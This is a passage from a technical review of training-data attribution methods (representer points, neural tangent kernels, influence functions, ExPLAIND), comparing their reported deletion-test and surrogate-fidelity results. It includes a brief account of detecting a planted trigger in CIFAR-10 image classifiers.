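Each class has 5,000 or about 6,000 training examples. For ten test inputs per network, they ran a case deletion test on the examples with the most negative values. They deleted up to 10 per cent of the training data in steps of 2 per cent, retrained, and averaged the rise in the prediction score over the deletion sizes. They repeated this with 50 randomly initialised networks for each image dataset and 200 for each text dataset. The results in Tsai and colleagues are as follows, and higher is better:

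| Weights | Kernel | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AGnews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate derivative | Last layer (RPS-L2) | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Surrogate derivative | Neural tangent | 1.88 | 2.27 | – | – |
| Target derivative | Neural tangent | 2.41 | 2.81 | 1.10 | 1.88 |
| Target derivative | Influence | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Tracking | Last layer | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
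| Tracking | Neural tangent, before training | 3.18 | 1.35 | 0.63 | 1.81 |
| Tracking | Neural tangent, midway | 3.63 | 2.67 | 1.90 | 2.54 |
| Tracking | Neural tangent, after training | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Tracking | Influence | 3.66 | 3.46 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| TracIn | Neural tangent, 7 checkpoints | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| Random deletion | – | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

On the text datasets, the influence kernel covers only the last layer. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are around ±0.2 for most entries, but between ±0.25 and ±0.52 for the methods on MNIST, so many of the differences there could be due to chance. The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because their calculation treats ten predictions by the same network as independent observations.

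Leaving aside random deletion, RPS-L2 scores second-lowest on CIFAR-10, and on the text datasets only the original influence function does worse. Its score of 0.37 on Toxicity may not reflect how well it selects examples. If all the deleted examples belong to the opposite class, deleting 10 per cent of the data removes a fifth of that class. This alone would shift the log-odds by about 0.2 at the largest deletion size, and the better methods score far above that.

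The published scores cover only the deletion of negative examples, although the appendix also counts retraining runs for positive ones. Results for the positive (excitatory) examples would be useful, since people often look at those first.

### What the weights and the kernel contribute

Going from RPS-L2 to tracking weights with the final neural tangent kernel changes two things at once. The table makes it possible to separate them:

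| Change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AGnews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, last-layer kernel | +0.93 | +0.61 | +0.97 | +1.28 |
| New weights, neural tangent kernel | +1.64 | +0.99 | – | – |
| New kernel, surrogate derivative | −0.63 | +0.62 | – | – |
| New kernel, tracking weights | +0.08 | +1.00 | +0.74 | +0.42 |

On MNIST, the improvement comes entirely from changing the weights. On CIFAR-10, the weights and the kernel contribute about equally. On the text datasets, the weights account for more than half of the improvement if we change them before the kernel. Much of the weakness of RPS-L2 in these tests is therefore not due to its restriction to the last layer. Someone with access to the training run can improve it considerably without computing any gradients for the lower layers.

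Tracking may do better for two reasons. It counts examples that the network has already learned, and it uses the labels, while the surrogate derivative measures only how far the surrogate is from the network. With the neural tangent kernel, replacing the surrogate derivative with the target derivative, which also uses the labels, improves the MNIST and CIFAR-10 scores by about 0.5 each. Tracking improves them by a further 1.11 and 0.45, respectively, so both reasons seem to matter. The penalty could also contribute to the difference, since Tsai and colleagues used a single λ of 0.02 for the refit and RPS-L2 rankings can depend strongly on λ.

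Covering all layers isn't enough by itself, because the learned features matter more than the number of layers. On all four datasets, with tracking weights, the neural tangent kernel at the random starting parameters scores lower than the last-layer kernel after training. *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) found something similar when it used the neural tangent kernel to reconstruct a function from indirect measurements. At random initialisation, the kernel gave a poor reconstruction and far too little uncertainty. Most of the improvement in the reconstruction came within the first 100 epochs of training.

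The influence kernel did best on images, at least nominally, and badly on text. Tsai and colleagues' results contradict their suggestion that it did badly on text because it used only the last layer there. The plain last-layer kernel uses the same layer and tracking weights, but it scores 1.34 and 2.14 where the influence kernel scores 0.42 and 0.92. The only difference is the influence kernel's inverse Hessian, which they estimated with a stochastic approximation and a damping of 0.01. Either the estimate was poor or the correction is unsuitable for deleting hundreds of examples at once, as with the sparse classifiers.

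The text results have two further limitations. More than 90 per cent of the text networks' parameters are word embeddings, so the neural tangent kernel's advantage there may come from words shared between examples. The tracking formula assumes ordinary gradient descent, but Tsai and colleagues trained these networks with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step.

Memory is another constraint. Storing the gradients of all 12,000 training comments with respect to 1.6 million parameters takes about 77 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, so the surrogate derivative with the neural tangent kernel has no scores for text. These networks are tiny by current standards.

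### Surrogates for larger networks

Engel and colleagues applied the neural tangent kernel to standard networks, including a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and BERT models that judge whether an English sentence is acceptable. They summed the gradient products over all classes and divided by the lengths of the gradients, which makes the kernel a cosine similarity. They then fitted a linear surrogate to the training labels, with a separate weight for each training example and class. These weights are free parameters, whereas RPS-L2 uses loss derivatives.

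They compared kernels by the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities for the correct class, and by how often the two models made the same mistakes.

| Kernel | ResNet-18, tau | ResNet-18, shared errors | BERT, tau | BERT, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent, cosine | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Neural tangent, not normalised | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
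| Neural tangent, cosine, projected | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Activations from several layers | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Last-layer features, cosine | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

By Kendall's tau, the cosine version of the neural tangent kernel is best on both networks. Without the normalisation, it is hardly better than last-layer features, so covering all layers helped little unless training examples with large gradients were kept from dominating. Test accuracy would not have revealed these differences, because every surrogate came within 0.6 percentage points of its network.

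For BERT, however, the last-layer surrogate reproduced the network's mistakes more often than any version of the neural tangent kernel in the table. Someone trying to explain a mistake may care more about this measure than about tau. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that the results on shared errors make it less clear which kernel is best.

Another of their experiments tests the kernel without any weights. They placed a yellow square in a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled those images as one target class. The network learned to assign that class to any picture with the square. They then flagged a test image if at least three of its five most similar training images had the square. With the neural tangent kernel, this caught every altered test image and almost never flagged a clean one.

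Last-layer features failed, with a reported precision of 1.65 per cent and a recall of 50.61 per cent. By the usual definitions these figures can't both be right, because the clean and altered test sets are the same size, so a recall of 50.61 per cent would imply a precision of at least a third. The paper may have swapped the two columns, but the result is poor either way. Last-layer features may have failed because the network had learned to give pictures with the square the same last-layer features as ordinary pictures of the target class. The kernel built from activations in several layers did almost as well as the neural tangent kernel, so access to earlier layers seems to matter here, rather than gradients as such.

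The full kernel took 389 hours to compute for ResNet-18 and 1,200 hours for BERT on one graphics processor. Engel and colleagues cut this to 1.12 hours for ResNet-18 and 22 minutes for BERT by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix that reduces it to 10,240 numbers. This projection roughly preserves inner products, and the table shows that it reduced accuracy only slightly.

The computation time still grows with the number of classes. A faster version uses only the gradient of the sum of all logits, but it works poorly with the representer theorem. The theorem requires a stationary point, where the logits of a last layer without a bias sum to zero whatever the lower layers compute. The gradient of this sum with respect to the lower layers is therefore zero, and the kernel reduces to the last-layer similarity it was supposed to replace.

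Engel and colleagues also found that the training images with the highest attributions contributed little compared with the rest of the training set. They warn that a list of top examples can therefore mislead unless the user also sees the whole distribution of attributions. They add that earlier surrogates built on such kernels failed to reproduce how networks behave on images altered to fool the networks.

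### Scores that ignore the labels

A newer method drops the residuals altogether. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, use the neural tangent kernel of the trained network to build a Gaussian process, a model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. They score a set of training examples by how much the uncertainty about a test input would grow without it. If the assumed noise σ² is large, the score of a single example is approximately

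K(xᵢ, x)² / (2σ² K(x, x))

This too is a generalized representer. The weight is K(xᵢ, xᵢ)/(2σ²), and the kernel is the squared cosine between the two gradients. The formula doesn't use the example's label, so a mislabelled image can't rank highly because of a large residual. But the score is never negative, so users can't tell from it whether an example counts for or against a class. An image also gets the same score whether its label is correct or incorrect.

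The method has an advantage for groups of examples. It tends to pick different images, because a near-duplicate of one already picked removes little further uncertainty. Tailor and colleagues report competitive results at predicting the effects of deletion, finding poisoned training data and choosing small training sets. They use random projections to keep the calculation manageable.

### An exact sum over the whole of training

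The value of 1.11 in the two-layer example was wrong because it combined residuals from the whole of training with a kernel from the end. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, avoid this by using the appropriate gradients at every step. Each training step changes the logit by exactly the inner product of the parameter change and the logit's gradient, averaged along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. The parameter change is itself a sum over training examples, so the final logit splits into

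- the logit of the untrained network,
- one term for each training example, added up over all steps, and
- the effect of weight decay, which belongs to no training example.

In the two-layer network, this gives 0.10 for the starting parameters and 0.90 for the training example. Eichin and colleagues extend an earlier result to AdamW, an optimiser used to train many current models. With AdamW, an example's gradient continues to affect later steps through momentum.

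A computer has to approximate the average gradient along each line by sampling points. With 100 points per step, the sum reproduced all the classifications of a small convolutional network, a ResNet-9 and a small Transformer. With 10 points, it matched only 75 per cent of the Transformer's classifications. Eichin and colleagues also report that the sum accurately represents a language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

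The result is not a generalized representer, because the similarity changes from step to step and treats the training example differently from the test input. So an exact account of how training produced a logit doesn't have the form that the axioms require. Each term is still an example's share of the logit, not the effect of removing that example. AdamW divides each step by a running average of squared gradients from all the examples, so removing one would also change the steps that the others cause. The formula doesn't assign this effect to the removed example.

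The full set of scores has one number for every combination of step, parameter, training example and output. For a network with 95,000 parameters, 12,000 training examples and 1,000 steps, that is over a trillion numbers for a single logit. Summing the scores as they are computed avoids storing them all, but the method still needs the parameters from every step, or from a sample of steps if the user accepts an approximation.
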